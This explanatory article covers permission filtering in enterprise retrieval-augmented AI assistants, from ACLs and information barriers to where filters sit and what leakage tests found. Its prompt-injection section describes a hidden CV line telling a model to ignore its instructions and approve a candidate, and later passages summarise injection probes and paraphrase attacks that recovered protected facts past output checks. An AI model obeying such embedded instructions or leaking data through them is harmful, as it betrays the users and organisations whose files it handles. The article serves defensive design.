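# Access-control segmentation in enterprise AI: limiting what an assistant can retrieve by user group

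## How an enterprise assistant finds documents, and where permissions come in

Enterprise AI assistants answer employees' questions from a company's own files, such as contracts, policies, emails and meeting notes. The language model that writes the answers was trained on few or none of those files, so the software first searches the company's document store for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Access-control segmentation limits the search by user group, so an assistant working for a salesperson finds documents that Sales may read but not those that only Finance or Legal may open. Companies want this to keep files confidential and because a false or malicious document misleads fewer people if fewer people's assistants can find it.

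A hypothetical company has 1,000 people and 100,000 documents. Twenty of the people are contractors, who may read only 2,000 of the documents. When a contractor asks the company's assistant a question, the other 98,000 documents should not influence the answer. But in their basic form, the search methods these assistants use rank text regardless of who is asking.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program cuts each document in the store into chunks, because a whole contract or manual is usually too long and covers too many subjects to match against a single question. By default, OpenAI's tools cut at 800 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one) and overlap neighbouring chunks by 400. These figures appear in OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual of a product that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 26 August 2026, and in its *Vector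 Stores*, the reference page for the storage behind such searches. The overlap means that a sentence cut in half in one chunk usually appears whole in the next. It also repeats text, so a report of 8,000 tokens becomes 19 chunks, and nearly every passage is in two of them.

A separate neural network, the embedding model, then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (256 by default in the OpenAI manual) that work like coordinates. Passages with related meanings end up close together. Microsoft's documentation for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant gives the example of "dog", "cat" and "pet", which a search for exact words would treat as unconnected. The vectors go into an index, a structure that quickly finds the neighbours of any point.

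A question goes through the same embedding model and becomes a point in the same space. The system scores chunks by their closeness to it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

relevance(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The system keeps the k best-scoring chunks, the "top k", and pastes them into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. OpenAI's manual caps k at 20 for its GPT-4 and o-series models, within a budget of 16,000 tokens, which is exactly twenty full chunks. If the example company's documents average four chunks each, its index holds 400,000, and the model writes its answer from 20 of them. Whatever the search leaves out cannot leak into that answer, unless it entered the conversation earlier or was in the model's training data.

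OpenAI's tool and Microsoft's Azure AI Search both add a keyword search to the vector search, then use a reranker to score the best candidates again more carefully. Azure AI Search also offers agentic retrieval, in which a language model uses the question and chat history to split a complicated request into smaller queries. These subqueries run at the same time, and their results are then merged. Microsoft's costing example assumes three subqueries per question with up to 50 reranked chunks each, so one question can involve up to 150 candidate chunks. Each subquery needs the same permission check, because a single unchecked search can put a forbidden passage in the prompt.

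*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: raw sources, indexing, retrieval with reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. Access control is only one of the survey's four layers of defence. The other three protect the integrity of the store, harden the search against manipulation, and limit the influence of any hostile text the search returns. Of the 64 attack studies in the survey, 16 cover attempts to extract protected content, the threat that access control addresses most directly, while 42 cover attacks that begin by planting or altering content before the search.

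### Users, groups, roles and attributes

Companies had rules about who may read which documents long before they had AI assistants. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a handbook for US federal agencies, distinguishes authentication, which establishes that users are who they claim to be, from authorisation, which determines what they may then open.

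An access control list (ACL) specifies which users and groups may read or change a document. A user group is a named set of accounts. One entry for Finance on a budget file replaces 50 individual names, and a newly hired accountant can open every file that lists the group as soon as they join it. The weakness of ACLs is that somebody decides who gets access in advance, and that decision stands until somebody reviews it. Hu and colleagues note that users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries.

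Role-based access control assigns permissions to job functions. The example company might create a payroll approver role that can open salary files, and give it to two people in Finance and one in HR. Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, using a rule about the attributes of the user, the attributes of the document and circumstances such as the time or the user's location. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a hospital rule that lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The hospital can give a new nurse access by assigning the right attributes, without changing the rule or the records. Roles can imitate such rules, but the number of roles can grow quickly. If the company's contractors worked on ten sites, and access depended on the site and on whether the person had finished safety training, the company would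 need 20 roles for its 20 contractors. The guide's term for this is "role explosion".

Lists and roles are in some ways special cases of the attribute method, since a list tests the attribute "identity" and a role-based system tests the attribute "role". This simplifies building an assistant, because all three methods reduce to a function that takes a user, a document and, where they matter, the circumstances, and returns permit or deny. However, the search returns chunks of documents, and the text of a chunk doesn't include its document's permissions, so the indexing program has to copy each document's permission label on to every chunk.

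### Search ranks by relevance, not by authorisation

Nothing in the cosine score refers to an ACL. Suppose a contractor at the example company asks the assistant what the company will pay for site work next year, and four chunks come out on top, with these invented scores:

| Source of the chunk | Relevance | May contractors read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finance's budget forecast | 0.91 | No |
| Legal's notes on renegotiating contractor terms | 0.88 | No |
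| Contractor handbook, chapter on pay | 0.79 | Yes |
| Sales price list for site services | 0.71 | No |

A system that passes on the top two gives the model the forecast and the legal notes. As a search it has worked well, since those are the best passages on the question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap, and in their tests at the software company Red Hat a search with no permission check returned another department's data for 98–100% of probing questions. They write the condition for secure retrieval as

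{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}.

Here D is the document store, q the question, u the user, θ a minimum score and P the access policy. The formula selects the documents that score above θ for the question and that the policy permits the user to read. With θ at 0.7, all four chunks in the table score high enough, but the model receives only the handbook because the policy doesn't permit this user to read the others.

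Relevance depends on the question and the document, while permission depends on the user and the document. A better embedding model or reranker therefore doesn't improve access control, and it can make an unfiltered system worse by finding a confidential passage that a cruder search would have missed. Some products also use the user's identity in ranking. Microsoft's search, for instance, gives weight to signals about the user and their close network. These signals can't replace permission checks, because a close colleague in HR may hold files that the user must not open.

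Unlike the formula, working systems often select chunks by rank instead of by score. The default score threshold in OpenAI's manual is zero, so the limit of 20 chunks determines where the list is cut off. It then matters a great deal whether the permission test comes before or after that cutoff.

Arceo and Narsing treat the model as untrusted and assume it could leak any text it receives, even if instructed to withhold what the user may not see. The permission test therefore has to happen before the software assembles the prompt.

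### The confused deputy

The formula also depends on whose account u refers to. The assistant has its own account and permissions, and a program with wide permissions acting for a person with narrow ones is an old hazard. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had special permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

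The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the request came from the compiler, so no component had broken its rules. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse any name in the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files in the directory were also sensitive, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters", drawing some authority from the customer and some from its licence, and has no way to state which it intends to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use.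 Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a customer who had no capability for the billing file could not supply one.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to enterprise assistants, which need permission to read a company's files and, to automate work, permission to write them. The quickest way to build such an assistant is to give it a service account, an account that belongs to a program, with access to the whole store. At the example company, the contractor can open 2,000 documents and the service account can open 100,000. If the assistant searches under the service account, u in the formula stands for that account, so P returns permit for every document and the search filters only by relevance. Even if every ACL in the company is correct, the contractor can still receive the budget forecast, because the system checked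 the assistant's rights instead of the contractor's. Arceo and Narsing count this among the standard faults of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks by calling other software and make those calls with their own credentials.

The alternative is to search with the identity of the person asking. Microsoft says that Copilot always follows the signed-in user's permissions, and that its index, which covers the whole organisation, returns only content the user can already access. The program that builds the index still needs broad access, because it has to read everything that anyone might search for. But each query carries the user's identity, which the index checks.

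Developers can also keep the service account, look up the user's groups and add them to each search as a condition, known as a group filter. The protection then depends on the application code adding the right condition every time. A store that receives the user's own identity can enforce the limit even if the developers forget to add the filter.

### Prompt injection

An assistant that searches with only the user's permissions still has a second master in Hardy's sense, because whoever wrote the documents can also give it instructions. Prompt injection is text in a document, or in anything else the model reads, that the model obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions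 and approve the candidate for interview. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the system directly.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, because database engines process them differently. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts the next token, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train models to give priority to the real instructions, and both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. David C doubts that any such measure will ever prevent prompt injection completely, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

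David C advises constraining the system from outside the model. He cites with approval a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. He has in mind the tools an assistant may operate, but the rule would be very restrictive if it also applied to search. Suppose the example company's finance director asks for a summary of next year's site costs, and the search returns a contractor's report among the budget papers. The assistant would have to finish the job with a contractor's rights, and the contractor's 2,000 documents do not include the budget. A group filter avoids this loss of access because it checks only whether the user may read each document. The finance director may read the contractor's report, so it passes the filter, and any instructions inside it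 enter the prompt next to Finance's confidential figures.

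## Group filters and information barriers: two different things

A group filter controls only which passages the assistant can retrieve. It doesn't stop the finance director from emailing the assistant's answer to a salesperson or pasting it into a file that the whole company can open. A company that must keep two departments from sharing information needs a wider policy, called an information barrier.

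### One request or a chain of steps

A group filter is a rule about one request. If G(u) is the set of groups that user u belongs to, and A(d) is the set of groups that document d's ACL lists as readers, the filter permits the read when

G(u) ∩ A(d) ≠ ∅,

which means that the two sets have at least one group in common. The result depends on the groups and the ACL as they stand at the moment of the search. What the user read yesterday makes no difference.

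An information barrier prohibits information from passing by any route between two segments, each consisting of a set of users and the documents that only they may read. People can read information in one document and write it into another, so a barrier between Finance and Sales holds only if no chain of reads and writes, and no email or conversation, carries Finance's information to a salesperson.

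A filter blocks single links in these chains. At the example company, it stops a salesperson from retrieving the budget forecast. But the permissions allow an accountant to read the forecast and copy two figures into a project plan, and they allow the salesperson to read that plan. The two figures can then reach Sales even though the filter works correctly.

Research on filters tends to consider only individual requests. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes that an assistant for military or company files should retrieve only documents that match the user's roles and security clearance, and concludes that this prevents leaks. The filter stops someone with a Confidential clearance from retrieving a document marked Secret, but the design has no rule against someone with a Secret clearance copying the answer into a file with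 a lower marking.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about the limit in *Privacy Conductor*, which tests a gate between an assistant and an invented store of clinical documents. The gate's decisions depend on the requester's role, the setting in which they hold it, the patients or other people assigned to them, and the document's permitted roles, sensitivity and subject. They do not depend on the wording of the question or on earlier requests. When the researchers paired each of 24 invented users with each of 105 documents, the gate followed its written policy in all 2,520 cases. An auditor can therefore predict any decision in advance. But the test took one pair at a time, so it could not detect a leak that needs two steps. The study also assumes that users act in good faith, and it excludes cases where the model repeats something from earlier in the conversation,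 because the gate "governs delivery, not utterance".

### Walls in banks and law firms

Information barriers come from professions in which one firm serves clients with opposing interests. A bank's advisers may learn of a takeover weeks before the public does, while its traders buy and sell shares in the companies involved. In 1968 the US Securities and Exchange Commission disciplined the broker Merrill Lynch over a similar conflict. Staff preparing a bond issue for Douglas Aircraft had learned that the company's earnings would fall, and the news reached favoured clients, who sold their shares. Merrill agreed to keep its underwriters' information away from its sales staff. Law firms have the same problem when they act for two competitors.

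Microsoft says the financial industry is the main driver of its information barrier product, because the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, reviews barriers and conflicts of interest at its member firms. An information barrier has to cover conversations as well as files, since a banker can tip off a trader by telephone.

### The Brewer-Nash model

Brewer and Nash (1989) turned this practice into a formal model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. Their example is an analyst who advises many companies. The model sorts the documents of the analyst's firm by the company they concern, then puts competing companies in the same conflict class. Two oil companies would be in one class and a bank in another.

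Let H(u) be the set of documents that user u has already read, c(d) the company that document d concerns, and k(d) that company's conflict class. The user may read d if, for every document d′ in H(u),

c(d′) = c(d) or k(d′) ≠ k(d).

New analysts have read nothing, so they may open any file. Once an analyst opens a file on Oil Company A, that analyst can no longer open any file on Oil Company B but can still open the bank's files. A colleague who started with Oil Company B is barred from Oil Company A's files instead. A firm therefore needs at least five analysts to cover a conflict class of five companies.

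A static group filter can't produce this result, because the two analysts have the same job and belong to the same groups. A company could imitate the rule with a second program that removes an analyst from the Oil Company B group when the analyst first reads an Oil Company A file. The filter would then enforce current group membership, but the second program would make the arrangement an information barrier.

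The reading rule is not enough on its own. Suppose one analyst reads Oil Company A and the bank, and another reads Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst puts a remark about Oil Company A in the bank's file, the second may read it, and neither has broken the reading rule. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule for writing. An analyst may write to a company's files only if the reading rule opens them and the analyst has not read identifiable information about any other company. Information that somebody has disguised so that nobody can recognise the company is exempt. (Integrity models turn such rules round, to keep untrusted text out of trusted files.)

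Under the writing rule, an analyst who has read about the bank and one oil company can't write to the files of either. The rule would be even more restrictive with an AI assistant, since one answer may draw on 20 chunks from many files. The company would also have to decide when a user has "read" a passage. If a passage counts as read when it enters the prompt, a general question about oil prices could accidentally bar an analyst from much of the industry, and the search would have to avoid mixing competitors in one list of results.

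### How a commercial product defines a barrier

Microsoft sells Purview Information Barriers for its Microsoft 365 office software. Microsoft says it restricts two-way communication and collaboration between groups of users in Teams (chat and meetings), SharePoint (shared sites and files) and OneDrive (each user's own files). It also covers basic plans in Planner, a task manager.

An administrator first defines segments using conditions on the company's user directory, such as "Department equals HR" or membership of a named group. Microsoft's *Get started with information barriers* gives a limit of 5,000 segments and lets each user belong to up to ten. Older set-ups that Microsoft has not yet upgraded allow 250 segments and one per user. However, Microsoft's *Information barriers attributes* advises companies to avoid overlaps and put each user in exactly one segment.

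The administrator then writes policies that either block a segment from communicating with other named segments or allow it to communicate only with them. Each policy covers one direction, so separating Sales from Research takes two policies to write and maintain. The product supports only two-way restrictions, so administrators can't block communication in just one direction.

In Teams, the software checks the policies when somebody adds a member to a team, starts a chat, invites a person to a meeting, shares a screen or places a call. For files, the test depends on the mode of the SharePoint site. Microsoft's *Use information barriers with SharePoint* defines four:

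| Site mode | Typical use | Who can open the site |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A site with no segment | Anyone with permission |
| Owner Moderated | Blocked segments working together under a site owner | Anyone with permission, or members only if the site has a Microsoft 365 group |
| Implicit | A site that Teams created | Members of the team's group |
| Explicit | A site with one or more segments | Users who have both a matching segment and permission |

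Explicit mode is stricter than a group filter because it keeps out users in the wrong segment even if the ACL lists them. It also disables company-wide sharing links. However, administrators can grant access to sites behind a barrier to programs that run under their own identity rather than a user's. An assistant built on such an account would again be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

Information barriers still differ from a Brewer-Nash wall because they assign a user's segment from the directory, not from what the user has read. An analyst who moves from Research to Sales joins the Sales segment and loses access to Research sites in Explicit mode. They can still read their old one-to-one chats with Research colleagues, which Microsoft makes read-only instead of deleting. The product would then let the analyst open Sales files after reading Research files, which the 1989 Brewer-Nash read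 rule would forbid if the two departments were in conflict.

Email is the largest gap in Microsoft's information barriers. FTI Technology, a consultancy, tested them in 2026 and found that they blocked Teams communication, OneDrive sharing and access to SharePoint sites in Explicit mode, but not email between the separated users. IDM's *Information Barriers Leave an Email Gap* reports the test and notes that the result matches Microsoft's own documentation. A company that wants complete separation has to set up rules in its mail system and test them separately. Until mid-2026, two colleagues on opposite sides of a barrier could also talk in a chat organised by an outside company. Microsoft scheduled a change for 15 to 18 June 2026 to apply the policies to those chats.

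### Whether Copilot respects the barrier

The evidence suggests that Information Barriers apply to the main Copilot assistant, but it is indirect. Microsoft's list of eleven Purview features that work with Copilot doesn't include Information Barriers, but it doesn't rule them out either. Copilot follows the user's own permissions, and a user in the wrong segment can't open a site in Explicit mode, so Copilot should not return the site's contents to that user. *Control 2.4*, an unofficial guide for financial firms, expects ordinary Copilot chat to stay within the barriers and tells firms to verify that it does. Checking is sensible because the protection depends on each site's mode, and sites in Open mode have no segment to test.

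Microsoft doesn't support information barriers in Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, and warns that the agent might return information that crosses them. The agent checks the permissions of the person who asks, but not those of everyone else in the channel. If an HR manager asks about a grievance in a channel that includes salespeople, the agent could summarise a file that the salespeople have no right to open. Microsoft warns the asker of this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

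Copilot's answers can also end up outside the barrier. Users can turn them into documents called Copilot Pages, which Microsoft used to keep in SharePoint Embedded, where it doesn't support barriers. Microsoft told customers that from mid-August 2026 new pages would go to OneDrive, where barriers apply. Existing pages stay where they are, and new pages in notebooks created before the change still go to the old storage.

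### Three cases at the example company

Suppose the example company has set up barriers between Sales and each of Finance, Legal and HR. Its assistant searches with the user's identity, and the filter works correctly.

A Finance executive still belongs to the Sales group because nobody removed her after she stopped running a sales region. When she asks the assistant for next year's price changes, the filter admits documents from both departments because it requires only one group in common between user and document. The answer mixes Finance's forecast with Sales's customer lists. The filter worked as designed, but the information barrier failed as soon as a member of Sales had Finance's information, even before she told anyone. If the company had approved her to work on both sides, as banks do for some senior managers, her access would be an exception to the policy rather than a breach, but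 the filter can't distinguish an approved exception from a forgotten group membership. Purview could handle the case better. If the company defines segments by department, she is in Finance only, and a Sales site in Explicit mode stays closed to her even though she is in the Sales group. If it defines them by group membership, the protection depends on whether administrators let one person belong to both segments, because one matching segment is enough to open a site.

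A lawyer moves notes on renegotiating contractor terms from a Legal folder to a company-wide site to share them with one colleague. The file and its chunks take on the permissions of the new location. Only 15 lawyers could retrieve the notes before, but now all 1,000 people in the company can, and a salesperson's assistant quotes them the next day. The filter worked correctly, since the ACL now permits the salesperson to read the file, but the barrier failed because Legal's information became readable in Sales. If Legal had decided to publish the notes, the ACL would be the same but there would be no breach. Purview would not prevent the breach either if the company-wide site is in Open mode, because the segment is assigned to the site and doesn't move with the file.

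An HR manager asks the assistant to summarise this year's pay disputes. The filter allows the HR files because she may read them. She pastes the answer into a planning document that she shares with the heads of Sales, and a week later the assistant retrieves it for one of them. The filter worked correctly in both searches, but the paste breached the information barrier. The planning document has its own ACL, which is not linked to the files used for the answer. Brewer and Nash's writing rule would have blocked the paste, because she had read HR's files and was writing to a file that wasn't HR's.

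Microsoft's sensitivity labels, markings such as "Confidential" that can also encrypt a file, partly address the third case. When Copilot drafts a new document in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook from labelled files, the draft inherits the highest-priority label among them, along with its protection settings. If that label encrypts the draft, people it excludes would be unable to open the file, wherever the HR manager saved it. But she can replace the label, and the draft in the third case would not inherit one because she pasted the text into an existing document instead of having Copilot create a new one.

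### Separating customers instead of departments

A software company that runs one assistant for many customers also has to keep their documents apart. Engineers call this arrangement multi-tenancy, and each customer a tenant. The mechanism can be the same as for departments, but the condition is stricter. If t(u) is the user's tenant and t(d) the document's, the system permits a read only when

t(u) = t(d).

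A document may list many groups, and an employee may belong to many, but here each has exactly one tenant. If the system checks the tenant on writes as well as reads, no chain of reads and writes inside it can carry information from one customer to another, because every step stays within one tenant. The filter then comes close to being an information barrier, though information could still cross through software faults or routes outside the system, such as email between two customers' staff.

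Departments can't be separated as cleanly as tenants. People change jobs or sit on several teams, and much of a company's work involves passing information between departments, so a rule as strict as the one between tenants would stop the business. Vendors' promises reflect this difference. Microsoft offers Copilot customers "data isolation between tenants", but within an organisation it promises only that Copilot will follow the customer's own permissions. If those permissions are too broad, Copilot's answers can include information that the user shouldn't see.

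A law firm or consultancy is a single tenant, but its clients may be competitors who expect their information to be kept as separate as that of two customers of a software company. The firm could give each client its own segment and allow no overlaps, but its staff move from one client to another and take the first client's secrets with them. Brewer and Nash addressed this problem by making a person's right to read depend on what that person has already read.

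## Where the filter is applied: before, during or after the search

An assistant can check a user's permissions at several points between the question and the answer. Each check can use the same ACLs and groups, but its position affects how far a forbidden passage gets through the system before it is removed, and how much software has to work correctly along the way.

### One filtered question, step by step

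Suppose a contractor at the example company, an electrician, asks the assistant about overtime pay. If the software filters inside the search, the program behind the assistant does roughly this:

```
answer(token, question):
    user   = authenticate(token)
    groups = expand(user)
    rule   = user in allowedUsers or any of groups in allowedGroups
    chunks = search(embed(question), rule, k = 20)
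    reply  = model(instructions + question + text of chunks)
    log(user, groups, question, ids of chunks)
    return reply
```

1. The program authenticates the user. The electrician has already signed in, so the request carries a token, a signed statement from the company's identity system of who is asking. Only the token counts. If the electrician types "I am the finance director", the user is still the electrician.

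2. It expands the user's groups, because a directory can make one group a member of another. The electrician is in Site Electricians, which belongs to Contractors, and the ACL of the contractor handbook lists only Contractors. The program starts with the groups that list the electrician directly, adds every group that contains one of those, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. Without this step the assistant would not find the handbook.

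3. It builds the condition. Each chunk d in the index has two fields, allowedUsers and allowedGroups, and the condition admits the chunk when

   u ∈ allowedUsers(d) or G(u) ∩ allowedGroups(d) ≠ ∅.

This is the group filter with an extra clause for files shared with one named person, and G(u) is now the expanded set. If the directory doesn't respond, the program should refuse the question, because a search without a filter covers the whole store.

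4. It sends the question's vector and the condition to the search engine, which returns the 20 best chunks among those the electrician may read.

5. It assembles the prompt. In a longer conversation the prompt also includes earlier turns, and these may contain passages that the user has since lost the right to read. Arceo and Narsing list this build-up of old context as a separate route for leaks and check permissions again at every turn.

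6. It logs the user, the groups as they stood at that moment, and the chunks that went into the prompt. An investigator can then find out which files influenced an answer and which group membership let them in.

Step 3 assumes that one person will read the answer, but a shared channel may have fifty readers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, permissions have to fit all of them. Under that principle, the program would admit a chunk only if it passes the test for every reader. Microsoft's Channel Agent doesn't meet that standard because it tests chunks only against the permissions of the person who asks.

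### Copying the permissions into the index

The condition is useful only if every chunk carries its two lists. The indexing program adds them when it cuts and embeds the documents. For files in SharePoint, the matching steps are:

1. Read the file together with the permissions that apply to it. Most files have no ACL of their own and inherit one from their folder or site, so the program has to follow the inheritance.

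2. Translate each entry into a permanent ID from the company directory, since people and departments change their names. SharePoint also has site groups, such as Members and Visitors, which exist only within one site. The program replaces each of these with the people and directory groups inside it.

3. Cut the text into chunks and embed them.

4. Write the user IDs into allowedUsers and the group IDs into allowedGroups, on every chunk of the file.

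5. Repeat step 4 whenever the ACL changes, and delete the chunks when somebody deletes the file.

In Microsoft's SharePoint pattern, a chunk of the budget forecast would look something like this, with invented values:

```
id:            "budget-forecast-07"
text:          "Site services, next year: ..."
vector:        [0.12, -0.48, 0.05, ...]
allowedUsers:  ["u-0117"]
allowedGroups: ["g-finance"]
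```

User u-0117 might be the chief executive, who isn't in Finance but has personal access to the forecast. If files average four chunks each, changing the permissions of a site with 3,000 files means rewriting 12,000 records, and the index enforces the old permissions until the update finishes.

Azure AI Search gives developers two main ways to use such fields. With a security filter, the index stores the IDs as ordinary text, and the developer's code adds the condition to each search. The service only compares strings, so the application must send the right groups. With built-in document permissions, the developer marks the fields as permission fields and forwards the user's token with the search. The service then works out the user's groups and applies the condition itself, so steps 2 and 3 of the query run in Microsoft's code instead of the company's. This method can also copy ACLs automatically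 from some sources, including SharePoint.

A company can avoid copying ACLs by keeping permissions in a separate service that the assistant consults for each question. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes how to do this with an open-source service. The assistant first asks for a list of the documents the user may read, then restricts the search to that list. If a contractor may read 2,000 documents and a manager 60,000, the manager's list is thirty times as long.

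### Where a forbidden passage stops

Pre-filtering applies the group filter before or during the search, while post-filtering removes forbidden results afterwards. Some systems do neither and rely on checking the finished answer or instructing the model.

| Where the test happens | How far a forbidden chunk gets | What has to work besides the permission labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate index for each group | The search never opens its index | The code that chooses which indexes to open |
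| Condition inside the search engine | The engine leaves it out of the results | The engine's filter, and whatever supplies the user's identity |
| Check on the results | The application holds it briefly | All code between the search and the prompt |
| Check on the finished answer | The model reads it and may use it | A scanner that recognises the information in any wording |
| Instruction to the model | The model reads it and may use it | The model's obedience |

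Separate indexes are the easiest approach to understand. Finance's chunks go into one index and Sales's into another, and the assistant searches only the indexes of the user's groups. A document that three groups may read needs three copies, or a separate index for that combination of groups. The indexing program uses the access labels only to decide where a chunk goes, but the application has to choose the right indexes for every search. The application's own account can usually open all of them, so one wrong index name can let a salesperson search everything in Finance's index.

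Putting the condition inside the search engine is called predicate pushdown. A predicate is a test that each record passes or fails, and the application "pushes it down" by giving it to the engine instead of testing the results itself. In a database such as PostgreSQL, the developer can add the condition to the query as a WHERE clause. This works as long as every query has the clause, including queries added later.

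Row-level security removes that dependence. An administrator attaches the rule to the table, and the database applies it to every query, even one with no condition. But PostgreSQL exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner, so the rule has no effect if the assistant connects as either. When all employees share one assistant, their queries all reach the database through the assistant's connection. The application still has to identify the employee behind each query, and if it identifies the wrong one, the database applies the wrong person's permissions.

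Some researchers have tried to build the permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes Trans-RAG, a system that transforms each policy's vectors differently, so that a question matches documents under its own policy but not under others. Another scheme rotates each policy's vectors. Rotation doesn't change the angles between them, so cosine search within a policy still works, and several policies can share an index without a filter. But because the angles are unchanged, someone who obtained the rotated vectors could still tell which documents under the same policy resemble one another.

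Post-filtering is the most common approach, according to OpenFGA. The assistant searches the whole store, checks each result with the permission service, and passes on those the user may see. In OpenFGA's example, the search returns three documents for a user, Carl, who may see only the roadmap. The method suits searches with a manageable number of candidates. When selectivity (the share of the store that a user may read) is low, post-filtering can remove nearly every result, as would often happen for the contractors, who may read 2%. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) shows a system that uses the permission service SpiceDB and can check permissions both before and after the search.

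A post-filter can leak information even when it blocks every forbidden passage. Suppose a contractor asks about job cuts at one site, and the assistant replies that it is showing 3 of 20 results. The contractor now knows that 17 confidential passages match the question. *Privacy Conductor* raises a similar concern about the order of results, since a ranking computed over sensitive content can carry information that the user has no right to. In that study, the search therefore returns only document identifiers, and a gate checks each document's labels before the system fetches any text. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) extends the point to assistants that query databases. When a question is ambiguous, such an assistant may offer a menu of customers or projects, which can itself reveal a secret project, so the permission check has to come before the menu. In the database field, *Plaintext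 Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies how much forbidden data an attacker who can freely choose queries could recover from filtered results alone.

A check on the finished answer comes after the model has read the retrieved text. Companies often already own data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for sensitive content. The Cloud Security Alliance regards such scanning as a backup to limiting what the assistant can fetch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, measured how much one kind of output check misses. Their guard removed any run of text that matched eight consecutive tokens (words or word pieces) of a protected source, and no answer copied a passage of 20 tokens. But a simulated attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, Qwen3-8B,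 because the answers gave the facts in other words. A group filter that keeps the source out of the prompt avoids this problem because the model has no protected text to paraphrase.

An instruction such as "do not discuss Finance documents with contractors" is weaker still, because prompt injection can override it.

### What the leakage tests measured

Arceo and Narsing found 98–100% leakage without a permission check. They created three departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 invented documents each, and tested four versions of an assistant, two with a permission gate and two without. In each pair, one version ran its searches and model calls on the client (the user's side), and the other ran them on the server. Each version received 300 probes in which a user from one department asked about another department's documents.

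Both ungated versions leaked at least one forbidden chunk on nearly every probe, and both gated versions leaked none. The probes deliberately asked for forbidden material, so these results don't show how often ordinary questions would leak. In a separate benchmark, with artificial vectors that made the departments' documents very similar, ungated search leaked on 52% of queries.

Arceo and Narsing also sent each version 90 probes containing prompt injections, such as commands to ignore the rules or claims to be an administrator. The ungated versions returned another department's data for 72 of the 90 probes on the client and 56 on the server, while the gated versions again returned none. The gate's decision depended on the user's token, so the wording of the question could not change it.

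The two gated versions scored the same but don't offer the same protection. If the gate runs on the client, a user who alters the program can skip it and call an unfiltered search, which brings back the leaks of the ungated version. If it runs on the server, the user controls only the question, not the steps that follow. Even then, the guarantee depends on three assumptions the researchers make: the login system matches each token to the right department, nobody changes a document's ownership label after indexing, and any database that is supposed to apply a filter does so.

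Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of defences for RAG and concluded that late checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite the zero reported by Arceo and Narsing as evidence for filtering inside the database engine. However, that test used sqlite-vec, a small vector database that couldn't apply the condition during the search. Instead, the gate checked access to the store before the search and removed forbidden chunks afterwards. The result therefore also supports post-filtering, at least when the filter has no bugs.

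A much larger test of assistants' long-term memory had similar results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) examined the exact text that each design gave to the model, and reports that a search with no permission check put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 prompts. Two designs that checked permission before ranking put none into 200,000 prompts, and three alternatives, including separate stores and a post-filter, put none into 180,000. The tests also caught all 71 errors that the researchers had planted in an earlier version of the code to make sure the tests could detect a fault.

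These results seem to contradict the best-known figure cited against post-filtering. Liu and colleagues write that the retrieve-then-filter pattern "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". They take the number from *Authorization-First Retrieval*, a 2026 paper by Namboothiri, and don't explain whether "exposes" means that forbidden passages appeared in the candidate list or reached the model's prompt.

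The 86.1% figure more likely counts queries that put forbidden text on the candidate list, where only the post-filter keeps it from the user. Namboothiri's central requirement is that permission should decide which documents can become candidates at all, so a forbidden candidate is a failure even if a later check removes it. A high figure is also expected by chance. If permissions had nothing to do with relevance, a user who may read 90% of the store would have at least one forbidden chunk among 20 candidates in about 88% of searches (1 − 0.9²⁰). If forbidden text had instead reached the prompt in 86.1% of queries, the filter in the test must have been faulty or absent.

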